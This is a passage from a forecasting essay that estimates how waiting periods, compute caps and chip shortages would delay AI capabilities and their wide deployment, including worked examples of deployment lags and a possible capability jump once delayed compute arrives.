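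Other proposals would interfere more with research. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

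Taking compute away from research has a much larger effect in the group's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research on capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, by a year. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this research, so the limit would remove about three quarters of it. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would take almost 11 months to make up that loss. In this model, a cut in research compute delays progress by about as long as compute takes to grow back.

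All these estimates come from forecasting models in which AI increasingly automates its own development. If it doesn't, a waiting period would delay later capabilities less, because the new AI model would contribute less to developing the next one.

### When a capability first exists and when people can use it

Forecasts usually give the date when an AI system will first be able to do a task. Many of the economic effects depend on a later date, when there are enough chips to run the system for everyone who wants it. A company can reach the first date sooner by concentrating its best chips on one project, but this leaves fewer for customers.

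Some capabilities exist for months before the public can use them. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration finished training between July and October 2026, and the company hadn't released them when METR published its report in November. Companies can also delay releases for safety or commercial reasons, so scarce compute isn't the only cause of the gap.

OpenAI's use of its own agents indicates how much computing capacity widespread use would require. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. If a million people each used $2,400 worth a day for 250 working days a year, the total would be $600 billion, 12 times what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. List prices include a profit margin, and few workers would need as much computing as an AI researcher, but a million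 people is a tiny fraction of the world's office workers.

A compute lag could delay the wide use of an AI system more than its first existence. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company has just enough chips to run a new system for its own staff, and wide use needs 100 times as many copies. Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and better software cuts the computing each copy needs by two-thirds every year. Wide use would follow after ln 100 / (ln 2.5 + ln 3) = 2.3 years. If capacity growth stopped for two years from the day the system first worked, wide use would take 3.2 years. The stall would delay wide use by 11 months without changing the date the system first existed.

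Faster efficiency gains would shorten this delay. If running costs fell ninefold a year, which is at the slow end of the price declines Epoch AI has measured, the same stall would postpone wide use by about seven months. Companies would also sell the available capacity to the customers who pay the most, so the delay might range from nothing in some industries to years in others.

Scarce compute gives little protection against a cyberattack or an automated research project once the capability exists, because either needs only one capable system and enough chips to run it. A lag would delay large effects on employment more, because those require many copies of the system.

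### What a lag would give those preparing for advanced AI

A lag could give safety researchers and governments more time, but estimates of how much they need differ. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the illustrative case above, a compute stall of two to three years would provide roughly that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Larsen and Dean expect their proposal to provide an extra year, which they think is most likely not enough, and they would use it to set up a more durable policy.

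Time gained from a chip shortage is also less useful than a deliberate slowdown of the same length. Safety researchers need compute for their experiments, and they may lose it first if companies prioritize products. Companies can also respond to a shortage by moving chips from serving customers to capabilities research, which would barely change the date when a capability first exists. A lag also does nothing about models that already exist.

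Satellite images show most large data centers more than a year before they open, so governments can estimate how much capacity is coming and when. Outsiders get much less warning of algorithmic progress, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic illustrate. A forecaster who watches only construction could therefore wrongly conclude that AI progress has slowed.

Delayed capacity could also cause a jump in capabilities when it arrives. If compute stalled for two years while algorithms kept improving, and all the postponed capacity then started up at once, compute would rise 25-fold, assuming growth of 5 times a year. Effective compute would immediately return to its old trend, so the stall would not delay later milestones. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ, time horizons would lengthen about fourfold as soon as companies had trained models on the new capacity, which would normally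 take about 14 months at the seven-month doubling time. Institutions that had adjusted to slow progress would have to respond to more than a year of change at once.

How likely this is depends on what caused the delay. If chip factories are the bottleneck, capacity will recover only as fast as they can make the missing chips. If power or permits are the bottleneck, buyers may have chips in storage and buildings almost ready. One decision could then allow several sites to start operating together, as might happen when Texas lifts its pause on connecting large data centers. A full 25-fold jump is still very unlikely, because buyers who know that power will be late tend to postpone their chip orders, and large sites open one building at a time.
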